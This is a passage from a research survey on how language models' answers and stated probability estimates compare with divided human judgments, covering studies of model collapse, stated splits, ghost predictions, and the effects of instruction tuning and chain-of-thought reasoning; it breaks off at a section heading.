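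A model's probabilities can move closer to the human split even as its accuracy falls. Chen and colleagues compared a reasoning model from the Qwen family before and after its chain of thought on the ChaosNLI items from MNLI. Its accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.4%, but its average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human votes also fell, from 0.093 to 0.080, which means a closer match.

When people are closely divided, it is hard to tell which answer most of them favor, because a small panel can easily have a different majority from the population. A model that always answers yes could therefore seem to disagree with most people when it agrees with them. Taubenfeld and colleagues calculate directional alignment only for dilemmas on which at least eight of their ten annotators agreed, where the panel's majority is unlikely to differ from the population's.

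*The Moralization Corpus* (2025) uses a similar threshold for pooled answers. It compares 35 model configurations with five annotators on whether passages of text moralize. At least 80% of the configurations opposed at least 80% of the annotators in only twelve cases. With five annotators, that threshold excludes every 3–2 vote, so the count leaves out cases where the models agree on the answer that a narrow human majority rejects. To find those, researchers would need panels closer to ChaosNLI's 100 people per item.

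## What models answer when people are divided

Researchers have given dozens of models cases that divide people and compared the models' answers with people's. A single model mostly gives the same answer each time, and models from different developers mostly agree with each other. Models disagree more on these cases than on cases people find clear, but still much less than people do.

### Advice on everyday dilemmas

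Taubenfeld and colleagues built their dilemmas from psychological questionnaires, using a method they call STAR. They collected 260 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and kept the 155 they could rephrase as advice. Gemini 3, a Google model, wrote 16 scenarios for each of these. Three annotators checked every scenario, and all three accepted 2,262. For each accepted scenario, ten other annotators from a pool of 550 people, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, then chose the better of two actions. In one scenario, a manager who fears layoffs as much as the rest of the team does asks whether to admit the fear or hide it.

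The researchers tested 25 models from 2024 and 2025, including Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They measured agreement as the share of answers on the more popular side, which ranges from 50% for an even split to 100% when all answers are the same. On cases where the annotators split about evenly, agreement among 20 answers from a single model averaged more than 91%. Agreement among ten models from different families, with one answer from each, was above 83%.

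Chance inflates these figures a little. A model with no preference would seldom split 20 answers exactly 10–10, so it would show about 59% agreement, and ten such models would show about 62%. A panel of ten can also split 5–5 when the population leans one way. But even if 70% of the population preferred one action, a model that matched the population would show only about 70% agreement. Neither effect comes close to explaining 91% or 83%.

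Models do not always choose the side most people prefer. On dilemmas where at least eight of the ten annotators agreed, some of the strongest models leaned towards the unpopular action in 15–20% of cases. Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) often did little better than chance when the human majority was around 80%. In the layoffs scenario, 90% of annotators preferred hiding the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it. Since models can miss majorities this large, there is little reason to expect them to identify a 60/40 majority reliably.

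A model's description of its own general tendencies is a poor guide to its advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked the 25 models to rate their agreement with the questionnaire statements, and all of them rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale. Yet in scenarios on which fewer than 70% of annotators agreed, most of the models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Finding out how a model resolves divided cases therefore requires testing it on such cases.

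### The instruction to pick one action

The prompt told models to commit to one action, so the 91% does not measure how often they would take a side without that instruction. If they were allowed to hedge, they may well give a balanced account of both options.

The instruction could also make a model's answers more uniform than its preferences. A model that rates one action slightly higher and always recommends that action will give the same advice all 20 times. But the prompt did not specify which action to choose, so a model could have followed it by recommending each action about half the time. None of the 25 models came close to doing so on the evenly divided dilemmas.

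The annotators faced a similar choice. They could select a neutral option but did so in only 7% of votes, and leaving those votes out did not change the main conclusions. But the comparison ignores the wording of the models' advice, because the researchers recorded only which action each reply recommended. A reply that recommends admitting the fear but explains why many managers would hide it counts the same as one that dismisses hiding it.

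Repeated answers from one model are also a poor match for answers from ten people, because one annotator who judged the same dilemma 20 times would probably give the same answer each time. The ten-model comparison is closer to a human panel, and a preference for consistency cannot explain its results, because nothing requires different models to agree.

But it has its own weakness, because Gemini 3 wrote the scenarios and was instructed to make one action preferable in some of them. If Gemini's wording contains cues that influence other models more than they influence people, the models will agree on dilemmas that people consider open.

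The instruction to commit may matter less for a successor that learns from recorded advice, because a record that lists only the recommended action would leave out the hedges anyway and show nearly the same action every time. Taubenfeld and colleagues raise the related concern that a model advising millions of people today will push all of them in the same direction, and that those who switch to another assistant are unlikely to hear a different view.

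### Moral judgments from an online forum

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested moral verdicts instead of advice, using posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users reply with a verdict and their reasons. The Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 rewritten dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. The researchers asked each model for as many judgments as people had given. Each judgment consisted of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and a short explanation.

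The ten models are from an older generation than the newest ones in STAR. They include OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini and three models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 series. At temperature 1, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the OpenAI models differed from the human share by 0.25 on average. A panel that drew its answers from all the models came slightly closer, at 0.22.

Those averages are less impressive than they look. The dilemmas are split about evenly into five bands by the share of commenters who agree, from 50–60% to 90–100%, so the average majority is about 75%. A program that always gave the forum's majority verdict would be off by about 0.25 on average, and so would one that predicted 50% for every dilemma.

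Collapse is easier to see near an even split, where the gap rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the panel. At an exactly even split, a model that always gives the same verdict has a gap of 0.5. A gap of 0.34 corresponds to a model that gives one verdict 84% of the time, so on average the collapse was only partial.

That average could also come from a mixture of complete collapse and good matches. With about 32 judgments from people and 32 from the model, even a perfect model would differ from the human share by about 0.10 by chance. A model that collapsed completely on six dilemmas out of ten and was off by only that 0.10 on the other four would also have an average gap of 0.34. Russo and colleagues observed that even the best models often defaulted to one verdict on the most divided dilemmas, usually "acceptable", so at least part of the gap probably comes from complete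 or nearly complete collapse.

A model's answers hardly vary at temperature 0, so the results at that setting show roughly which side the models favoured. The average gap grew to 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap would have been about 0.25 if these models had always settled on the forum's majority verdict, so they must have settled on the minority verdict fairly often.

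The commenters are not a representative sample of the public, because they use this forum, feel comfortable judging strangers and choose which posts to answer. They can also read earlier replies before writing their own, so their verdicts may not be independent.

Russo and colleagues tried to reproduce the forum's mix of users by assigning each prompt an age and gender drawn from users' self-descriptions. The average gap was 0.29, no better than without these personas. A second version, which used profiles inferred from the commenters' activity elsewhere on Reddit, gave a gap of 0.27. This suggests differences in age and gender do not explain the gap, although adding two demographic facts to a prompt is a weak way to imitate a community.

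The commenters read the original posts, while the models read more abstract versions written by GPT-4o-mini. If a rewrite left out the detail that commenters were arguing about, even a model that judged exactly as people do would miss the disagreement. Riedler and colleagues' experiment with captions and photographs shows how much answers can change when the form of a question changes.

The researchers rewrote the posts because models train on large amounts of Reddit text and might recognise the forum. They then asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether each rewritten dilemma came from r/AmITheAsshole, and kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged. This filter makes models less likely to repeat memorised material, but it also selects unusual posts, since typical ones would be easier to recognise. The results therefore describe dilemmas unlike the forum's usual ones, and models might match people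 more or less closely on the other 92.8%.

### The reasons behind the verdicts

Two people can call the same behaviour acceptable for different reasons, so Russo and colleagues also compared the explanations. They used a language model to extract the values each explanation mentioned, then grouped the results into 60 values such as autonomy, honesty and compassion. Five annotators reviewed and corrected the groups.

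The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine values appeared on both top-ten lists, but people mentioned less common values, such as inclusivity, communication and child welfare, more often than models did.

The gap is smaller within individual dilemmas. The researchers used a measure that is 0 when every explanation mentions the same value and 1 when the values are spread evenly. People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. This may be because people also focus on a few values in each dilemma, but vary them more between dilemmas than models do. For example, commenters might raise different concerns about a quarrel over a wedding and a quarrel over a loan, while a model might explain both in terms of autonomy.

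Some of the difference between 81.6% and 35.2% may come from the method. Forum comments are informal and varied, while the models wrote short explanations in a fixed format, so the software may have extracted a wider range of values from the comments partly because of their style. The boundaries between the 60 groups are also uncertain, because the automatic grouping separated the values only weakly before the annotators corrected it. Still, only a large error would account for the whole difference.

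A narrow set of reasons would affect a successor model even if the verdicts matched people's. If it inherited 100 explanations of why a blunt remark was acceptable, and most appealed to the speaker's autonomy, it would have little evidence that other people accepted the remark because it was honest or because the listener had asked for an opinion. These reasons lead to different verdicts when a blunt remark is false or unsolicited. The models can use other reasons, since Russo and colleagues narrowed both gaps by prompting them with values sampled from human comments.

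### Whether models disagree where people do

Even if models agree too much, their remaining disagreements could be useful if they occur on the cases that divide people. Nakamura, Tan and Yean tested this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), using texts from 14 published political science studies. The three, all doctoral students, classified 100 texts from each study and gave 13 models the same written instructions. One task was to decide whether United Nations speeches treat climate change as a security threat. Another was to identify moral rhetoric, and one contested sentence compared a health system to a highwire act from which families might fall.

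The models appeared between May 2024 and April 2026, so the study covers newer systems than STAR or the Moral Dilemma Dataset do. Five date from 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The older ones include small open models such as Mistral 7B.

Nakamura and colleagues set aside one of three coders' labels and counted a text as clear if the other two coders agreed and ambiguous if they didn't. They then compared each model's labels with the held-out coder's, and repeated this for all three coders. In the seven studies where the coders were more consistent, the models' average agreement with the held-out coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. In the other seven, it fell from about 0.81 to 0.65.

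When two coders disagree on a text, the held-out coder must agree with one of them because there are only two possible labels. Every ambiguous text is therefore a 2–1 vote with the held-out coder in the majority, and 0.66 means that the models gave the majority's label on about two thirds of these texts. A model would get about the same score if it gave the majority's label two thirds of the time on each text, or if it never varied its answer to any text but matched the majority on two thirds of them. The drop in agreement shows that models and people diverge mostly on contested texts, but not whether any single model varies its answers to the same text.

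Comparing the models with each other gives more direct evidence. In the more consistent studies, two randomly chosen models gave different labels about 8% of the time when all three coders agreed and about 27% of the time when the coders split. I obtained these percentages

 from the study's own measure, Gini impurity, which is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. It rose from 0.075 to 0.250.

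Texts that divide models also tend to divide people. For two of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues asked subject specialists to label the ten texts in each on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first set and 60% of the time on the second. Disagreement between models can therefore help researchers find texts that divide even experts, although this check covered only 40 texts and five specialists.

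Repeated runs of a single model were much less informative. The researchers ran seven open models ten times on each text at temperature 1 and counted the texts on which the label changed at least once. Among texts that split the coders, the label changed on 41% with GPT-OSS-20B, 31% with Llama 3.1-8B and only 2% with Gemma 3 27B. A model with a 90% chance of giving one label on each run would change its label at least once in ten runs on 65% of texts. Most of these models were therefore close to collapse on most contested texts, as in STAR. The newest of the seven dates from August 2025, so the test does not show whether GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 would vary more.

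Changing the prompt revealed uncertainty that repeating it did not, because a model can give the same answer ten times and still switch when the instructions change. The researchers wrote 64 versions of the instructions by adding or removing parts such as the definition and the classification rules. In the more consistent studies, two random versions led Gemma 3 27B to different labels about 16% of the time on texts that split the coders, compared with 6% on texts that did not. However, some of these changes altered the task itself, because a prompt without classification rules leaves more for the model to decide.

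In one study, much of the disagreement between coders came from vague instructions rather than differing views. When the researchers wrote clearer instructions, agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also moved closer to the coders.

### Replacing one person or a whole panel

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that models and attentive people are "observationally equivalent" as coders. They ask whether a model agrees with a person about as often as another person would, and a model can do that with one fixed answer per text. Their conclusion need not contradict the collapse in STAR, which compares the variety of a model's answers with that of a whole panel's.

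The table puts the results on a common scale: the chance that two answers to the same divided case differ. If a share *a* of *n* answers is on the more popular side, that chance is:

chance that two answers differ = 2 × a × (1 − a) × n ÷ (n − 1)

This formula gives an upper limit when applied to an average agreement rate, because agreement varies from case to case. The forum figures are approximate and are based on an assumed exactly even split among people.

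| Divided cases | Newest models | Two people | Two answers from one model | Two answers from a pool of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice dilemmas in STAR, split about 5–5 | Late 2025 | 56% | At most 17% | At most 31% |
| Forum dilemmas, split about evenly | Early 2025 | About 50% | At most about 28% (OpenAI models) | At most about 33% |
| Political texts, split 2–1 | April 2026 | 67% | No comparable figure | 27% |

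The figures for pools are similar even though the tasks and models differ. Models disagree with each other more on contested cases, as Nakamura and colleagues found, but still much less than people do. The human figures are somewhat too high, particularly for the political texts, because the researchers chose those cases for having split a small panel. Two new coders would probably disagree on fewer than 67% of the 2–1 texts.

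The 27% also depends on which models are in the pool. The pool includes several small models from 2024, whose mistakes add to the disagreement. The five models from 2026 come from only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and might agree with each other more often. A company that replaced three human coders with three of today's leading models could therefore lose more of the disagreement among human coders than the table suggests.

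Pools can come closer to people on other tasks. Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026), in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, gave models human annotators' instructions for natural language inference and treated each generated answer as a participant. They varied the answers by changing the sampling settings, using models of different sizes from the same family, and combining different models. These ensembles could produce label distributions similar to people's, but also produced idiosyncratic judgments and patterns of disagreement. Their explanations were longer than people's and much less varied in style.

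The type of task may explain part of the contrast with STAR. Disagreements about inference often concern how strictly to read a sentence, and models of different sizes may well differ on this. Advice on personal dilemmas is closer to what developers train assistants to give, so training may push different models towards the same recommendations.

A pool of language models can also match the split in people's answers for the wrong reasons. On the item about wax models in a museum, for example, the pool could match because one small model answers "entailment" to almost everything. That model would also dissent on items where people all agree, so anyone using the pool to find contested cases would send clear ones to human reviewers. For this reason, Kulmizev and colleagues advise against directly replacing annotators with models where the diversity of human judgment matters.

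### Answers that no annotator gave

When a yes/no question divides people, a model can only give an answer that some of them gave, but on a rating scale it can give one that nobody did. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) call this a ghost prediction in *The Ghost Annotator*. They looked for such predictions in four collections of online posts that people had rated for hate speech, acceptability, offensiveness or violence on four- or five-point scales.

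The researchers estimated each model's uncertainty by checking how unusual its prediction was compared with predictions on a separate set of rated posts. Uncertainty tended to rise with disagreement between annotators, though the link was weak for the violence ratings. Smaller models generally made more ghost predictions, but larger models were more confident in the ones they made. A company that sends only low-confidence answers to human reviewers could miss these cases.

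The larger models that Lai and colleagues tested had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, compared with 1 and 1.5 billion for the smaller ones. All came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families released in 2024. The comparison does not show whether confidence in such answers keeps growing in the far larger models behind current chatbots.

A ghost prediction is not necessarily a mistake. Three of the collections averaged fewer than six ratings per post, so another annotator might have chosen the model's answer. The offensiveness collection had about 32 ratings per post, and its annotators used an average of 92% of the points on the scale. It also had the fewest ghost predictions, as we would expect when so few answers are left unused.

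Lai and colleagues also compared the models' ghost predictions with the rating patterns of different groups of annotators. When they built the models' profiles from the other three collections, men aged 18–30 from Sub-Saharan Africa were consistently the least similar to the models, and women aged 30–50 from Oceania were the most similar. The researchers suspect that the models' training text underrepresents these men's views. But the results were almost identical across all four models and all three collections, so the method may partly measure how each group uses the rating scale. When the profiles came from the offensiveness collection, the most and least similar groups varied by model.

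## Whether models can state the split, and whether reasoning helps

In early tests of whether models reproduce human splits, researchers treated a model's own answers, or the probabilities behind them, as its prediction of the split. They did not ask the model to estimate the split.

Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, compared models' label distributions with human votes on ChaosNLI and part of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's collection. They asked each model to label each item and built a distribution either from the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens or by sampling many answers and counting the labels. They measured the distance from the human votes with the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

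The result depended heavily on the method. Stable Vicuna, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters, was 0.33 away from people when measured by its token probabilities and 0.50 away when measured by its samples. For one version of GPT-3, sampled answers were 63% accurate when it chose a label by number and 49% accurate when it had to write the label's name. Larger models were not always closer to people. A later GPT-3 version with 175 billion parameters was further from people on all three parts of ChaosNLI than RoBERTa, which has 355 million parameters but was trained on labelled examples of the task. The models did even worse on the items people disagreed about most.

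Ni and colleagues point out a weakness in these tests, which is that the prompts asked for an answer without mentioning that people might disagree. A model that gave the same label 100 times had therefore done what the prompt asked. Meister and colleagues got much more accurate results from GPT-4 by asking for percentages instead.

Later researchers therefore ask models for the split directly. For SimBench, Hu and colleagues tell the model that it is a group of people, such as crowdworkers in the United States, and ask what percentage of the group would choose each option. Ni and colleagues give the model the annotators' guidelines, tell it that people may read an ambiguous post differently, and ask for the share who would say yes.

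### How accurate stated splits are

Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on SimBench, which covers 20 datasets, including opinion surveys from several continents, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles and ratings of jokes. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, where 100 is a perfect match with people's answers and 0 is no better than giving every option the same share. The total variation distance between its predictions and people's answers averaged 0.19, compared with 0.35 for giving every option the same share. On the manager's message, an error of 0.19 would mean stating 41% or 79% instead of 60%.

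Of the 45 models, 34 scored below 20, including ten below zero. All ten have 13 billion parameters or fewer. A company would have done better, on average, to assume an even split than to use the distribution from any of these ten.

Larger models usually did better. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models scored −0.15 with 8 billion parameters, 16.56 with 70 billion and 28.40 with 405 billion. Across eight models, scores had a correlation of 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, but only 0.48 with results on competition mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025 and models have improved greatly since, so the best current models may well score above 40.80. But a correlation across eight older models is weak evidence of how far above.

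Scores also varied widely by type of question. The leading models did best on surveys of opinions and attitudes, scoring up to about 60 on a set of American surveys. They were less accurate about people's choices in moral dilemmas and between gambles. On questions about manipulating others, conspiracy theories and the funniness of jokes, even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess. Hu and colleagues connect this to other studies suggesting that safety training makes models worse at representing views that developers discourage. That would matter for value terms, because the minority on a divided case may hold such a view.

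Models' estimates were worse when they were asked about a particular group. The scores of five leading models fell by 1.3 to 4.6 points when the prompt specified one attribute, such as age or religion. The largest drop, almost 10 points, was for groups defined by how religious they were. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed most, so the drop is probably smaller on ordinary questions. Still, a model that roughly estimates the overall split on "demeaning" may be much less reliable about who makes up the 40%.

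### Instruction tuning helps on some questions and hurts on others

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They sorted questions by the normalized entropy of the human answers, which measures how evenly people split, from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 when every option gets the same share. For a yes/no question, a 95/5 split has an entropy of 0.29, and the 60/40 split on the manager's message has an entropy of 0.97.

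Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions with the strongest consensus. The gain shrank steadily as people became more divided and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes/no question is a split of about 76/24. Above that entropy, tuning lowered the score, and by this measure the manager's message is well inside that range.

To find out why, Hu and colleagues separated the effect of tuning into two parts. They first estimated how tuning changes the spread of a model's predicted distribution and found that it lowers the normalized entropy by 0.11. They then estimated how the score changes with that spread, comparing models with the same tuning status, and found a gain of 15.6 points for each unit of entropy. Multiplying the unrounded estimates gives the effect of the narrower predictions:

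effect through narrower predictions = −1.74 points

The rest of the effect, which they attribute to better instruction following, was +6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72 points. Tuned models are therefore better on average, even though tuning makes their predictions too narrow for divided questions. The reason reward training narrows a model's answers depends on what the training rewards.

Only the tuned models stated their splits, so part of the +6.46 and some of the narrowing could come from switching from token probabilities to a better method. The calculation cannot separate the effects of this switch from those of training.

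A base model can also do well on divided questions without recognising them if it spreads probability widely on every question, just as a constant prediction of 50% does well on them. This may explain part of the base models' advantage on these questions. After adjusting for differences between models and datasets, the base models' average distance was about 0.25 lower for an even split than for complete agreement, while the tuned models' was about 0.10 higher.

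Training on human choices had a different effect from instruction tuning. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on data from psychology experiments, scored 8.54, compared with 1.21 for the base model and 16.56 for the instruction-tuned version. Centaur did better on divided questions than on consensus ones, while the instruction-tuned model did the reverse, and neither was good at both.

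### Stated splits compared with sampled answers

Ni and colleagues compared stated splits with sampled answers more directly, by getting both from the same models. They tested 60 setups, combining five model sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, with three approaches to reasoning, two ways of obtaining the split, and prompts with or without worked examples. They ran these on five datasets: one of hate speech, three of emotions in online comments, and one of preferences between chatbot replies. They left the largest models out of the comparison between stated and sampled splits because sampling them was too expensive.

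In 118 of 120 matched comparisons on divided cases, the split a model stated was closer to the human split than the split among its sampled answers was. For example, on divided hate speech cases, Qwen2.5 32B, answering without reasoning or worked examples, was off by an average of 0.24 when it stated the split and 0.47 when its answers were sampled.

That win rate overstates how well the stated split did, because the sampling prompt asked for the majority label. Even a perfect answer to that prompt would be off by at least one third on every divided case, so the stated split only had to beat a method that was bound to fail on those cases.

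The random samples of 1,000 cases are a fairer test because they include many cases on which annotators agreed, where giving the same label every time is correct. Stated splits were still closer than sampled ones to the annotators' split in 92.5% of comparisons. But this may partly reflect hedging. If a model is unsure which label the majority chose, stating 60% produces a smaller error when it is wrong than giving the same label ten times. Sampling predicted the majority label better in about 72% of comparisons. A company should therefore sample repeatedly if it needs a gold label and ask the model for the split if it needs a soft label.

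The stated splits were also poor in absolute terms. Always answering 50% on the divided cases would give an error of at most 0.167. Only a handful of the 150 results on those cases had a lower error, all on the sets for negative and ambiguous emotions. Even these may not beat always answering 50%, because its average error could also be below 0.167.

Ni and colleagues used variance correlation on the random samples to test whether stated splits identify contested cases. They also trained two small models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, to predict the share of annotators who said yes, using 2,000 labelled items for most datasets and 1,250 for chatbot preferences. The table gives the best result for the language models and the best for the small models. This comparison favours the language models, because their best result was chosen from 30 setups and the small models' from two.

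| Dataset | Variance correlation, language models | Variance correlation, small trained models | Error on divided cases, language models | Error on divided cases, small trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Positive emotions | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Negative emotions | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Ambiguous emotions | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
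| Chatbot preferences | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

The correlations in the second column show that language models can partly tell contested cases from clear ones. Even a correlation of 0.46 means the model's variance accounts for only about a fifth of the differences in human variance. With panels this small, though, a perfect model would also have a correlation below 1.

On four of the five datasets, a small model trained on human labels identified contested cases better than the best language model. The exception was the chatbot preference dataset, where the small models had their lowest error on the divided cases, but their predictions were almost unrelated to how much annotators disagreed. They probably predicted a share near 50% for nearly every pair of replies.

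Neither worked examples nor larger models did much to improve the stated splits. Adding five worked examples to the prompt brought models closer to people on divided cases in only 37% of comparisons, and it made every result worse on the divided chatbot preferences. Larger models predicted the majority label better in 87% of settings but came closer to people on divided cases in only 57%. The steady gains from size in SimBench may therefore come partly from its questions on which people mostly agree.

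### Reasoning before stating the split

A chain of thought could help a model estimate disagreement by covering how different people would react. It could also commit the model to one interpretation and lead it to overestimate how many people share that interpretation.

Ni and colleagues found that, on divided cases, a chain of thought improved the stated splits of RLHF models in 70% of 50 comparisons. Most of the benefit appeared when the prompt had no worked examples. In that setting, a chain of thought cut the average error by 0.03 to 0.07, depending on the dataset. But RLVR models, which write long chains of thought by default, were closer to people than their RLHF counterparts in only 18% of comparisons.

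Making the RLVR models reason longer did not reliably improve the splits they stated on divided cases. To extend the reasoning, the researchers replaced the marker that ends it with the word "Wait", a technique that improves results in mathematics. Doing this once improved the stated split in 60% of comparisons, and doing it twice improved it in 57.5%. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect.

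To see what went wrong, they read 40 cases on which DeepSeek-R1, an RLVR model, and DeepSeek-V3, its RLHF counterpart, gave very different estimates. In 85% of them, R1 focused on the guidelines and assumed that all annotators would apply them the same way, while V3 considered how people from different backgrounds might react. For a post that accused "the left" of desperation before an election, R1 reasoned that the left is not a protected group under the guidelines, whereas V3 reasoned that people who identify with the left might find the post offensive.

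This would explain why the RLVR models were weaker only on divided cases. On the random samples, they were closer to people in 62% of comparisons, because most of those cases are clear and it is roughly correct to assume that everyone applies the guidelines the same way. Narrower predictions, like those that instruction tuning produces, are more accurate on consensus cases but less accurate on divided ones.

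The 18% figure does not prove that RLVR damages a model's estimates. On four of the five datasets, when the prompt had no worked examples, the RLVR models had a lower average error on divided cases than RLHF models answering without reasoning. Their clearest disadvantage was against RLHF models that also reasoned. Four of the five RLVR models are distilled versions of R1, smaller models trained to imitate its output, so their behavior may come from imitation as much as from reward training.

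In SimBench, reasoning made almost no difference to models' scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 40.80 to 39.46 with a reasoning budget, and GPT-4.1 fell from 34.55 to 33.11 when asked to think step by step. DeepSeek-V3 gained 0.27 points with reasoning, and o4-mini gained 1.22 at high rather than low reasoning effort. Hu and colleagues suggest that step-by-step deliberation is too rational to predict people who often answer by instinct. The changes may also be small because reasoning helps on some of the 20 datasets and hurts on others.

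### Swapping the reasoning between models

To test what the reasoning text itself contributes, Chen and colleagues gave seven open reasoning models, including Qwen3 30B and GPT-OSS 20B, the ChaosNLI items as multiple-choice questions. They inserted reasoning that one model had written into another model's context and recorded how the second model scored the options. Models that read the same text should give similar results if the text determines the outcome, whereas each model's results should change little from text to text if the model determines it.

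The answer differed between the top choice and the rest of the distribution. The table shows how much of the variation came from the reasoning text and how much from the model that read it. Neither explains the remainder alone.

| Result | Items | From the reasoning text | From the model reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top answer | MNLI | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy of the top answer | SNLI | 98.6% | 0.2% |
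| Divergence from human votes | MNLI | 8.7% | 83.3% |
| Divergence from human votes | SNLI | 22.2% | 67.7% |
| Match with the human ranking of labels | MNLI | 13.1% | 71.1% |
| Match with the human ranking of labels | SNLI | 3.3% | 81.7% |

If the text argues that an item is neutral, a model that reads it will almost certainly choose "neutral", but the model's own tendencies determine whether "entailment" or "contradiction" comes second, and by how much.

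The 99% figure may reflect the last line of the reasoning more than the argument before it. Chen and colleagues cut each chain of thought into ten segments and recorded the option scores after each one. On MNLI, the text explained only 4% of the variation in accuracy at the halfway point, 65% after nine segments, and 99.5% at the end. Reasoning of this kind often ends with an explicit conclusion, such as "so the answer is neutral", which largely determines the model's answer.

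Reasoning usually brought the models' distribution of answers closer to people's. When each model used its own reasoning, the divergence between the two distributions fell in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, and both exceptions came from Seed-OSS 36B. But accuracy on MNLI fell for five of the seven models.

How much this improvement means depends on how the researchers turned scores into probabilities. They divided each option's raw score by the sum of the scores instead of using softmax. If a model gives three options scores of 20, 18 and 16, softmax produces probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%, while dividing by the sum produces 37%, 33% and 30%. The researchers' method therefore makes most distributions look flat, regardless of how the model would actually answer.

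Dividing scores by their sum can also create differences between models that behave identically. Scores of 10, 8 and 6 give the same softmax probabilities as 20, 18 and 16, but dividing by the sum gives 42%, 33% and 25% for the first set and 37%, 33% and 30% for the second. Some of the variation that Chen and colleagues attribute to the model could therefore come from the scale of its scores. They report that softmax gave consistent results, and the conversion does not affect the ranking of labels, so the main contrast does not depend on this choice.

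The size of the divergence is still hard to interpret. After reasoning, the models' average divergence on MNLI ranged from 0.072 to 0.083, close to the roughly 0.08 that a uniform guess would get on an item that people split 60/30/10. These results show that reasoning tends to move a model in the right direction, but not that the model ends up with a good estimate of the split.

### Why the findings on reasoning differ

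Ni and colleagues warn that RLVR-style reasoning harms predictions of disagreement, while Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models usually move closer to people as they reason. Both findings can be right because the studies made different comparisons.

| Comparison | How researchers obtained the split | Cases | Effect on the match with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: same model, with less or more reasoning | Stated by the model | 20 mixed datasets | Between −1.4 and +1.2 points out of 100 |
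| Ni and colleagues: RLHF models, without or with a chain of thought | Stated by the model | Divided yes/no cases | Closer in 70% of comparisons |
| Ni and colleagues: RLVR models against RLHF counterparts | Stated by the model | Divided yes/no cases | Closer in 18% of comparisons |
| Chen and colleagues: reasoning models, before and after a chain of thought | Scores of the answer options | Natural language inference | Closer in 19 of 21 combinations |

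The most important difference between the two studies is what they compared. Chen and colleagues compared a reasoning model with the same model before it had reasoned, which is not how people normally use it. Ni and colleagues compared reasoning models with different models. A reasoning model can do better after reasoning than before and still do worse than an assistant with different training. The studies agree more closely where their designs are most alike, since Ni and colleagues also found that a chain of thought helped the RLHF models.

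The method matters too. Chen and colleagues read a model's scores while it is choosing the correct label, and those scores show how it ranks the alternatives. A stated split is an estimate of other people's answers, and it can be wrong because it assumes that everyone follows the guidelines. Reading the scores would not reveal that mistake.

Finally, the tasks differ. A chain of thought can work through the possible readings of a sentence, but whether a post is hateful also depends on who is reading it. Close attention to the guidelines can obscure that dependence. This explanation is less certain than the other two because no comparison in the table changes only the task. For value terms, the hate speech results are probably the better guide.

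### Whether models know more than their answers show

Models seem to have some information about human disagreement that their answers leave out. Ni and colleagues found that, in 95% of their comparisons on random samples, the splits models stated tracked human disagreement better than their sampled answers did. A model could not achieve this by hedging by the same amount on every case. DeepSeek-V3's remarks about how the left might react to a post also show that a model can raise a minority's objection before expressing it as a number.

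However, the information is coarse. A model can use it to rank cases by how contested they are, but rarely to determine whether a given case splits people 60/40 or 80/20. On cases already known to be divided, assuming a 50/50 split did at least as well as nearly all the stated splits. A company could reasonably use stated splits to decide which messages to send to human reviewers, but not to replace the reviewers' votes.

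A gap between a model's answers and its stated split is not necessarily a fault. A person can be sure that the manager's message is demeaning and also know that many colleagues would disagree. To measure the gap properly, researchers would compare both a model's own repeated judgments and its stated split with the votes of a large panel. Ni and colleagues did not collect the models' own judgments, so their results do not show how firm those judgments would have been.

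## How training turns a majority into a single answer

When people disagree on a case, developers can lose the minority's answer by reducing annotators' labels to a majority vote, fitting one reward model to everyone's preferences, training the assistant to maximize that reward, or telling it to use a default label for unclear cases.

*Sample What You Say* (2026) lists typicality bias among the other proposed causes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as annotators' tendency to prefer familiar text to novel text. Annotators could therefore prefer a reply that gives the conventional verdict even when they disagree with that verdict.

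### Training on majority labels

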